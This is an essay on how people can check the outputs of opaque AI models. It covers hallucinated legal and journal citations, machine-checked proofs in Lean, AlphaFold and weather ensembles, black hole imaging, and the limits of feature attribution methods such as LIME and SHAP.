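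The total is a minimum, though. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations probably go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. The count may also over-represent the errors that are easiest to catch. An analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings, reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A clerk can catch an invented case by looking it up, but somebody has to read the judgment to catch a misdescribed one. If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, recorded errors could fall faster than actual errors.

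The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief he had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the rulings they cited or misrepresented them, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The corrected draft came from the same model as the first, and he could not have told from its wording which quotations were real.

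Scientific journals have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 2025 alone produced 146,932 hallucinated citations. A separate audit in The Lancet checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and flagged only 4,046 as fabricated, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The first audit also covered preprints and gave an estimate, while the second counted individual references whose titles appeared in none of four large databases. These differences may explain part of the gap, but it is so large that the true number is very uncertain.

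The trend is clearer, since the rate in the Lancet audit rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first weeks of 2026. Language models are the most likely cause, though the researchers do not rule out increased activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. The false references fitted the paper's subject, named real researchers and had plausible dates. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Review articles, which doctors use when they write treatment guidelines, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers.

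## When can a result be checked without understanding the model?

A clerk can check whether a case cited by a language model exists by looking it up in a court database. Her evidence comes from the database, so she doesn't need to know why the model wrote the citation. Scientists and mathematicians often check the results of opaque models independently too, but their checks vary widely in how much they cover.

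### Suggesting a hypothesis and justifying it

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which people establish whether it is true. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses this distinction to explain why scientists benefit so much from networks that trouble philosophers. He argues that opacity matters mainly when scientists treat a network's output as a finding. If they use the output only to decide where to look, and then establish the finding by other means, they don't have to justify the output.

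His clearest case concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities, such as a volume, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They could imagine a connection between the two kinds of quantity but did not know what it was. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so there was very probably a connection to find. They then measured which inputs mattered most to the network's accuracy, and three stood out. From these the mathematicians built a new quantity, the "natural slope", and guessed how it was related to the signature. They constructed unusual knots that broke their first guess, revised it, and proved that every knot K of a large class (the hyperbolic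 knots) satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj is the injectivity radius (another geometric quantity), and c is a fixed constant. The knot's geometry therefore limits how far twice the signature can differ from the slope. The proof does not depend on the network, so the theorem would still be true if someone found a bug in the training code.

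Duede's other, less clear-cut case is a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory and 0.5 for random guessing. The researchers compared the network's map of probabilities with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions.

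Duede says that the improved theory stands on its own merits because it fits basic physics and predicts better than the old one. But a theory of aftershocks cannot be proved. The researchers picked the three quantities because they matched the network's predictions, so they may match its mistakes too. Researchers can check this only against earthquakes that played no part in the work. The network's opacity does no harm here as long as someone runs those tests.

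### Checking a proof

Mathematics allows the most complete checks. The easiest claim to check is that something exists, because anyone can inspect the example. Researchers reported in 2023 that they had used a language model to search for large "cap sets". In the case described here, a cap set is a collection of lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. The lists are added position by position, ignoring multiples of three. The model wrote short programs, a separate program ran them and scored the collections they built, and the better programs went back to the model as material for new ones. The search produced a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. Anyone can check this result without knowing how the language model works, by taking each of the 130,816 pairs of lists, working out the only list that would bring the pair's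 sum to zero, and confirming that this list is not in the collection.

A claim about every case needs a proof, which may be too long for anyone to read. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a supercomputer took over a month to check. No mathematician has checked a proof of the theorem without a computer's help. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that belief in the theorem therefore depended on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true outputs. That premise is about equipment, so people can support it only by experience, and Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly an empirical science.

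Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998, and compared the computer to memory. Suppose a mathematician remembers, during a long proof, proving a minor result that morning. She uses the result without first testing her memory, and her article will cite it without mentioning her memory. Burge thought her grounds for believing the result are *a priori*, meaning they do not depend on observation, although she would lose them if she had reason to think she was misremembering. In his view, Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning.

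Duede and Davey agree with Burge, but they think his argument works only for programs that are "mathematically transparent". At any moment, Appel and Haken could in principle have said which case their computer was examining and how. Duede and Davey imagine instead a neural network that has learned from examples to recognise whether a case can be four-coloured. It has never made a mistake in testing, and it approves all 1,834 cases in about a minute. A mathematician would have strong evidence for the theorem, of the kind a good track record gives, but not mathematical knowledge of it, because nobody could say what reasoning the network had performed, if any. Duede and Davey take the same view of a human genius who is always right but whose explanations nobody can follow.

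Duede and Davey propose attaching a transparent proof checker to the opaque model. The model has to write its proof in a formal language, in which every statement has an exact meaning. The checker confirms that each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. For example, if line 40 states that every multiple of 6 is even, and line 52 states that *n* is a multiple of 6, then line 53 may state that *n* is even. If line 53 stated instead that *n* is a multiple of 4, the checker would reject the proof, however convincing the surrounding text was. The checker does only what a patient mathematician would do, so Duede and Davey conclude that its approval gives people *a priori* knowledge of the theorem, even if nobody could understand the model or read the whole proof. If a model can't write out its proof, people have only its track record as evidence that the proof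 exists.

Somebody still has to trust the hardware, as Tymoczko could point out. But Appel and Haken's proof required the same trust, and mathematicians have always had to trust their own memories. Whatever we call this knowledge, the checker applies the same test to every proof, whether a professor or a neural network wrote it.

Mathematicians now use such checkers on major results, often with Lean, a widely used formal language that has its own checker. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that in November 2026 an unnamed internal model at OpenAI produced two papers about how fast computers can do common calculations. One gives a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, and a limit on how efficiently any circuit could compute it. The other sets a limit on multiplying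 matrices, which are grids of numbers. OpenAI published a Lean proof of a narrower version of the matrix result, and someone who cannot follow the argument can run the checker on the file.

OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts the month before, and soon withdrew three of them. All three came from the group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. We can't infer an error rate for the rest from these withdrawals, because three is a small number and other errors may not have been found. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research output and warns that some may contain problems, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche*. A formal proof matters much more when the publisher does not vouch for each result than when the work comes from an author with a reputation to protect.

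### What a checked proof leaves open

The checker could have a bug. Lean's designers reduce this risk by having a small core program do the final check, so that mistakes elsewhere in the system can't get a false proof accepted. Other people can also write their own checkers and run them on the same file.

A more serious risk is that the formal statement does not mean what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but carelessly defines "prime" so that every odd number counts. The proof is then trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The checker would rightly accept the proof because it is correct, even though the statement it proves is worthless.

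A milder version of this gap exists in OpenAI's result on multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps, so doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by eight. In October, OpenAI had shown that the exponent could be brought arbitrarily close to 2.25, where doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8. The November manuscript states that no method can do better, even one that uses division. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers only methods without division. The broader claim therefore rests on the manuscript alone, though the gap may be small because mathematicians have standard ways of removing division from such calculations.

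According to Kasanmascheff, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the best exponent is 2. The Lean proof rules this out for methods that don't use division, so it can settle the dispute for those methods without anyone comparing Sun's reputation with OpenAI's.

Somebody who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and its definitions and decide whether they express the intended theorem. This is manageable because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Models now often write the statements and definitions too. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, in 249 pages, each with a proof that a machine can recheck. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the help of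 the model that had found the results, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

A correct proof may also give people no understanding of why the theorem is true. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows. He could not prove that it falls exponentially, but an OpenAI model later did. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct, partly because there is a Lean version, but writes that he will need time to digest it. He found the account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

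People can even overlook an important result in a proof. The matrix manuscript argues that faster multiplication would make checking a list for a repeated item easier than is possible. One step in the argument is that any circuit for this task needs at least n(log n)ᵃ logic gates, where *a* is some positive constant. This bound grows faster than the length of the list, and researchers had been looking for one like it for general circuits since the early 1970s. OpenAI did not announce it. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two computer scientists outside the company, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the manuscript. Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone on the OpenAI team had seen its importance. A proof checker would not have pointed it out, because it tests whether each line is valid and does not identify which one answers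 a famous question. Nobody has fully checked this bound in Lean yet, so specialists still have to verify it.

A proof is a text, so people can still study it and come to understand it later. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. They did not need to understand the network to do this.

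### AlphaFold and the weather

Duede and Davey leave open whether scientists could build similar checkers outside mathematics. There are no axioms from which a program could derive a protein's shape line by line, so any check has to draw on what scientists already know about proteins, or on experiments.

The most important errors here are those Rathkopf calls "corrosive", which mislead scientists in substance and are hard to anticipate. An error can stop being corrosive once scientists know where to expect it, even if the model keeps making it. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a revised version of the argument, Rathkopf (2026) therefore looks at the whole workflow around a model. He thinks a workflow can be reliable even when its model is not, if other steps remove the model's errors or warn people about them.

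His main example is the structure that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 sometimes invents. Some stretches of protein have no stable shape, but the program may draw them as neat and compact. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, called this the biggest technical challenge of their generative approach.

AlphaFold 3's developers reduced the structure it invents in shapeless regions partly through training. They added predictions from an earlier program, AlphaFold-Multimer, which draws these regions as long, loose loops. This greatly reduced the invented structure but did not eliminate it. In 2025, Rathkopf had also credited AlphaFold 3 and GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, with physical constraints built into their training, but the revised version of the paper omits this claim. The omission seems right,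 at least for AlphaFold 3, because *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* reports that its design removed the need for such constraint terms.

The remaining errors have to be caught after the model has generated its structures. AlphaFold 3 produces many candidates for each molecule and ranks them. Part of the network estimates how far a candidate differs from the structure an experiment would find, which is a different task from generating one. The ranking also penalises candidates with overlapping atoms and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed, because loose regions are usually exposed. The program then gives each part of the winning structure a confidence score, and a low score means the region may have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues tested these scores on proteins outside the training data.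 Biologists can't see how the network produces the scores, so their reason for trusting them is that they did well in this test.

Weather forecasters limit the damage in another way. Because small differences in today's weather grow quickly, they produce many possible futures, called an ensemble, and see how often each outcome occurs. GenCast does this, as does SEEDS, the example Rathkopf discusses in the revised version. SEEDS takes a few forecasts from a conventional physics program and generates hundreds more that resemble them. Any one of these might be physically impossible. For instance, the pressure at each height has to fit the temperature of the air below, because warm air is lighter. A generated map might get pressure and temperature each roughly right but combine them in a way that cannot occur. The developers of SEEDS checked for some inconsistencies but admit they cannot rule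 out others.

In an ensemble of 512 forecasts, one forecast changes the share that show rain by about 0.2 percentage points. If ten impossible forecasts all wrongly showed rain, they would raise that share by at most two points. If 100 forecasts had the same flaw, the error could be almost twenty points, so the method depends on the bad forecasts being few and not all wrong in the same direction. Even if none of the forecasts are impossible, 30 rainy forecasts out of 100 do not automatically mean a 30% chance of rain. The developers corrected SEEDS's known biases and compared its probabilities with past weather that it had not been trained on.

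Rathkopf argues that discovery and justification are not so separate in practice, because scientists need reasons to think an output is reliable before they decide to pursue it. He is answering an objection, which he traces to Duede, that these problems matter little because outputs can be tested. Biologists can test AlphaFold's structures in the laboratory, and forecasters can wait for the weather. Rathkopf's reply seems right about AlphaFold, since the program would save biologists much less work if they had to determine every structure by experiment before using it. Duede himself gives protein folding as a case where scientists treat a network's outputs as findings.

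The philosopher Ramón Alvarado raises a harder objection, that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a method fails, which an opaque network does not reveal. Rathkopf answers that scientists need to know only the conditions in which errors occur, and enough about the subject to catch them. AlphaFold's developers knew that shapeless regions of proteins were a problem because biologists had studied them for years. Rathkopf accepts that without such knowledge, scientists may be unable to build a reliable workflow.

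Screening results against existing knowledge can fail where scientists would most like to make discoveries, because an unusual output may be an error or something new. Rathkopf raised this objection to the filter for diffusion models, but it applies to any such screening. If a protein folded in a way that no one had seen before, a program trained on known structures might give the correct answer a low score. Biologists could test that structure experimentally, but they would need some reason to choose it over all the others with low scores.

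### Black hole images

Astronomers have no laboratory in which to test a picture of a black hole. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world into an array with the resolution of a single dish as wide as the Earth. Because there are only a few dishes, the array records a small part of the signal, and many very different images would fit the data. Algorithms fill the gaps using assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth. The work is slow. Observations from 2018 led to a published image in 2024, and those from 2021 to one in 2025. Machine learning could speed this up, and Doboszewski and Elder set out four conditions for trusting it:

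- **Training data:** the examples cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- **Bias tracking:** researchers study and record the biases that their choices may introduce.
- **Benchmarking:** they first test the method where other methods have already given answers.
- **Robustness:** its results agree with those of independent methods.

They think an opaque method that meets the first three conditions could safely monitor familiar black holes at the resolution astronomers have already used. For anything beyond that, its results also have to agree with independent evidence. They see little need for the method to be explainable if these conditions hold.

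A search for asteroids in old Hubble images shows how people can check a model's results without understanding the model. Researchers trained a classifier on 1,488 asteroid trails marked by volunteers, and it found 2,487 possible new trails. Scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701. Almost a third of the classifier's finds went unconfirmed, but this did little harm because people looked at them before accepting them. However, the scientists checked only what the classifier had flagged, so they could not tell which trails it had missed.

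Poor coverage in the training data is harder to spot. In one cosmology project, a network estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. When researchers gave it galaxies from a different simulation program, it failed. They could not easily find out why, since they did not know what it had learned. Testing it only on the first program's galaxies would not have revealed the problem.

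Doboszewski and Elder worry more about the physical simulations that supply the training data than about the networks. To interpret images of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, astronomers simulate the hot, magnetised gas around it. The Event Horizon Telescope team compared these simulations with eleven observed facts, such as the source's size and how much its brightness varies. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Six less conventional ones did at first, but each failed at least one test when the team ran it for longer. The team could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the computation had introduced the error. Physicists wrote the equations themselves and used no machine learning, yet they do not know why the simulations fail. The simulations are also hard to check independently, because astronomers partly rely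 on them to work out the black hole's properties.

Any model trained on the simulations may inherit their faults. PRIMO, a machine learning method without a deep network, is fairly transparent as an algorithm, but it learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots. It produced an image of another black hole, M87*, about twice as sharp as the original. In the simulations, fine details correlate with coarser ones, so PRIMO can use coarse features in the data to fill in details too small for the telescope to see. No other method can confirm those details, and Doboszewski and Elder conclude that nobody should treat them as reliable.

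The case against PRIMO is weaker for the coarse features. Simulations match M87* much better than they match Sagittarius A*, and a version of PRIMO trained on random blobs could also reconstruct black hole images, though less efficiently. But PRIMO's developers chose its training simulations using an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the 2019 analysis of the same observations. So its agreement with the 2019 image is not fully independent evidence.

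The original image has better support. Astronomers trust its ring because several algorithms with different assumptions all produced one. They treat the bright spots on the ring as artefacts because the spots moved when the algorithm or its settings changed. This reasoning works only if the methods could have gone wrong independently. Ten networks trained on the same faulty simulations might well agree and all be wrong.

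### When no check exists or it comes too late

Astronomers can label the fine details of PRIMO's image as unconfirmed, and they could wait twenty years for a sharper telescope without harming anyone. In some other fields, people have to act on a result before they can check it.

A storm forecast is easy to check after the storm, but a town has to decide whether to evacuate before it arrives. Forecasters can partly compensate because they issue forecasts every day and soon learn how often a given kind is right. They have far fewer past forecasts to check for rare events, though, and rare events are one of the main reasons for building very large ensembles. Distribution shift is a risk here too, and forecasters need to understand the weather to recognise it, as Rathkopf points out.

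In medicine, a check may exist but be impractical to use on everyone. A biopsy can show whether a network was right about a tumour, but it hurts, carries some risk, and would make the network largely redundant if every patient had one. If doctors biopsy only the patients the network flags, they will catch its false alarms but won't find the tumours it missed until those patients fall ill. The asteroid search has the same gap, but the consequences in medicine are much worse.

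Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. Suppose a judge refuses bail because a risk score is high. The defendant then has little opportunity to commit the predicted crime, so nobody learns whether he would have committed it if released. Researchers can follow defendants whom judges released, but those people probably differ from the ones in jail, partly because the judges saw their scores. A jailed defendant who believes that his score is wrong cannot prove it by pointing to what he did afterwards, so he can only question how the score was produced.

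## Do feature attributions show what a model relied on?

A defendant who wants to challenge a risk score needs to know what the model relied on. If the model is a short formula, he can read this off the weights. For a large network, people usually turn to feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. An attribution is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after training, usually for a single output. Some researchers would rather build models that people can read directly, but attribution works on models that already exist.

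A small model can show how these methods work. It uses two marks on a loan applicant's record, A (a late payment) and B (an overdrawn account), to predict the probability that she will default. The score is 0.9 if she has either mark or both, and 0.1 if she has neither. If she has both, removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0.1. It is therefore unclear how much A contributed to her score.

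### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single input. To explain how a classifier labelled an email, the program makes many copies of the email with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula, like the one for rents, to the classifier's outputs. The fitting minimises

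Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, g(z) is the formula's output, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The program limits the formula to a few words so that people can read it, and the weights on those words are the explanation. For photographs, it greys out patches instead of deleting words.

The loan applicant's record has only four versions: both marks, A alone, B alone, and neither. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula gives A and B a weight of 0.4 each, but it predicts a score of 1.1 for the applicant, which is impossible for a probability. If each missing mark halves how much a version counts, A's weight is about 0.27. If each missing mark cuts it to a tenth, A's weight is about 0.07. Nothing in the model determines which setting is right, but the more LIME favors versions close to the actual record,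 the closer A's weight gets to zero, which is the effect of removing A alone.

Ribeiro and his co-authors accept that a linear formula may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest measuring how well the formula fits and reporting the result to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the copies are sampled at random, so another run can produce a different explanation of the same output.

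### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. One imagines the members joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings. The Shapley value of feature i is

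φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The number of features in S is |S|, and v(S) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

With two marks there are two orders. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9 and so adds 0.8. If A comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

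φ_A = (½ × 0.8) + (½ × 0) = 0.4

B also gets 0.4, and the two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the applicant's score and the score with neither mark.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. This is a good reason to use Shapley values to divide a score among features, but the applicant can't learn from a fair division of her 0.8 what her score would have been if she had paid on time.

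The method also needs a way to make a feature "absent", since most models can't run with blanks in the input. SHAP usually fills the gap with values from other records and averages the outputs. Suppose half of all applicants have A and half have B, independently of each other. The average score is then 0.7, and A and B get only 0.1 each, because their attributions must add up to the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. Changing the comparison therefore changes the attributions, even though the model and the applicant are the same as before.

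Comparing with an average can mislead even when the model is simple. In the rent formula, each kilometre from the centre lowers the rent by 30. If the average flat is six kilometres out, a flat at four kilometres gets an attribution of −30 × (4 − 6) = +60 for distance. A reader might easily conclude that greater distance raises the rent.

### Saliency maps and random weights

For images, attribution methods usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, the rate at which the network's score changes as each pixel changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that researchers often chose among methods by how good the maps looked, and they tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

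The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. Gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values along the way, stayed almost the same. In maps from another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised. By then the positive and negative values were scrambled, but a viewer could easily have missed this.

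Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

A method can pass these tests and still be unfaithful in other ways, and failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that one and passed. A picture of a single digit has little besides the digit for any map to highlight, so the original test may have been too harsh.

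### The impossibility theorem

A randomisation test can detect a method that ignores the model, but one that uses the model can still leave out what people want to know. The table compares the loan model with two others.

| | Either mark is enough | The marks add up | Both marks are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both marks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score with only one mark | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
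| Score with neither mark | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value of each mark | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fall in the score if A alone is removed | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Someone who saw only the applicant's score and the Shapley values could not tell which of these models the lender used, or whether clearing A from the record would help her.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for models whose inputs vary continuously, such as income. It has four conditions:

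- The attribution method is *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
- The method is *linear*. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline includes some cases outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
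- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones that behave one way near the input and bend differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a comparison input to the real one. Suppose a user wants to know from the attributions whether the output reacts to small changes in a feature. The theorem states that, whatever rule she uses,

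specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest probability that she answers "it reacts" for any model that does react. Specificity is the lowest probability that she answers "it doesn't" for any model that does not. If her rule is guaranteed to identify a reacting model at least 80% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to identify a non-reacting one more than 20% of the time. She could do equally well by ignoring the attributions and answering "it reacts" at random 80% of the time, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by no better than random guessing.

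The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single feature, where completeness fixes the attribution as the output minus the average output. If a borrower's score is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, her income gets an attribution of 0.1. The score could be either rising or falling with income at that point, because the rest of the curve can be adjusted to keep the average at 0.5. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because if such a model uses only one of them, that feature must get the same attribution.

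The theorem concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, so it does not imply that attributions are wrong half the time. A user who knows more about her model can do better. If she knows it is linear, for instance, the attributions show exactly how it behaves. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. They are reliable for sufficiently small changes, but not for larger ones.

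Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on ordinary networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used feature attributions to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. With SHAP and integrated gradients, the results were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The networks were small, so it's less certain how far these results apply to large modern models.

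Researchers studying cancer trials used Shapley values, a type of feature attribution, and took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, which does not follow.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For the loan model, this takes three extra runs, one without A, one without B, and one without both. Continuous inputs need many more. To find out whether a hospital's network reacts to a ten-pixel watermark on X-rays, one can change those pixels at random and watch the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs give a more than 90% chance of detecting a shift of over 1% caused by a 5% change in the pixels, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this approach is impractical for some questions.

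### Results since the theorem

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds to what a person already knows. The person starts with a set of functions that the model might be and learns the model's output for one input, which rules some of them out. An explanation is informative if it makes the remaining set less complex, measured roughly by how well functions in the set could fit random labels. By this definition, repeating the output as its own explanation is accurate but uninformative.

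Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the input). Gradients become informative if the function is known to be smooth enough, and SHAP does if the tree is known to be shallow. A developer could therefore make an attribution more useful by also disclosing how simple or stable the model is. In the loan example, the attributions would leave nothing uncertain if the lender also stated that the effects of the marks are added together. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act without such additional information.

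Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can go wrong even when every one of those SHAP values is exactly zero. SHAP combines data from different records, so with housing data it may run the model on a flat with ten rooms and 20 square metres. The model's outputs for such impossible flats can cancel out its real use of a feature. The paper also offers a fix, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the average covers the artificial combinations too. A small average then guarantees that dropping the feature has little effect.

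Feature rankings can also change when a model is retrained. If two features carry much the same information, a model can rely on either, and chance in the training may decide which. A ranking for a lender's model might put income first after one training run and the ratio of debt to income first after the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a proof, checked in Lean, that no ranking of such features can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging over 25 or more models makes the ranking stable, but leaves some features tied. This instability is a serious objection to treating a ranking as a discovery about borrowers in general. It is a weaker objection to using a ranking to explain one refusal, because the ranking may correctly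 describe the particular model the lender used.

Attributions can also mislead people about the world while being right about the model. Suppose a network detects a disease from a blood test that reads too high on some machines, and it corrects for this by subtracting each machine's known error. The error has nothing to do with the disease, but *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that popular methods give weight to features of this kind. The weight correctly shows that the network uses the machine's error, but a doctor would be wrong to read it as a sign of disease.

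Researchers now also apply SHAP to features inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP values of 116 internal features with the effects of altering each feature directly. The sizes of the values and of the effects had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28, so a large SHAP value was weak evidence that a feature mattered. The values also did not significantly predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

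### Three measures of faithfulness

It would be easier to choose between methods if everyone measured faithfulness in the same way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine why they don't. Three common measures use a score s(x), such as the probability the model gives to its answer for input x:

- **Infidelity** is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where I is a change to the input and φ·I is the fall in the score that the attributions predict. It is the squared gap between the predicted fall and the actual one, so lower is better.
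- **Sufficiency** is s(x) minus the score when only the cited features remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) minus the score after deleting the cited features. Higher is better.

Suppose the lender's explanation cites only A. Keeping only A leaves the score at 0.9, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is perfect. Deleting A also leaves the score at 0.9, so comprehensiveness is 0 too, which makes the explanation worthless by that measure. Citing both marks gives the best possible scores, 0 for sufficiency and 0.8 for comprehensiveness. But in a larger model, an explanation that cited every feature would normally do well on both measures without showing which features mattered.

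Infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries. The Shapley values predict that removing one mark lowers the score by 0.4, but the score doesn't change. If the tester removes one mark at a time, their infidelity is 0.4² = 0.16, while an explanation that gives both marks zero has an infidelity of 0, the best possible. If the tester removes both marks together, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 0.8, so their infidelity is 0, while that of the explanation with two zeros is 0.8² = 0.64.

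Such disagreements also occur in models without redundant features. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, all of which affect the score, and three explanations of the same output. Each explanation does best on a different one of the three measures.

Other checks also have weaknesses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a measure of whether the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. SHAP passes by construction, but an explanation that gave A the whole 0.8 and B nothing would also pass. Deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a sentence with half its words missing, and the score may fall because the input is strange.

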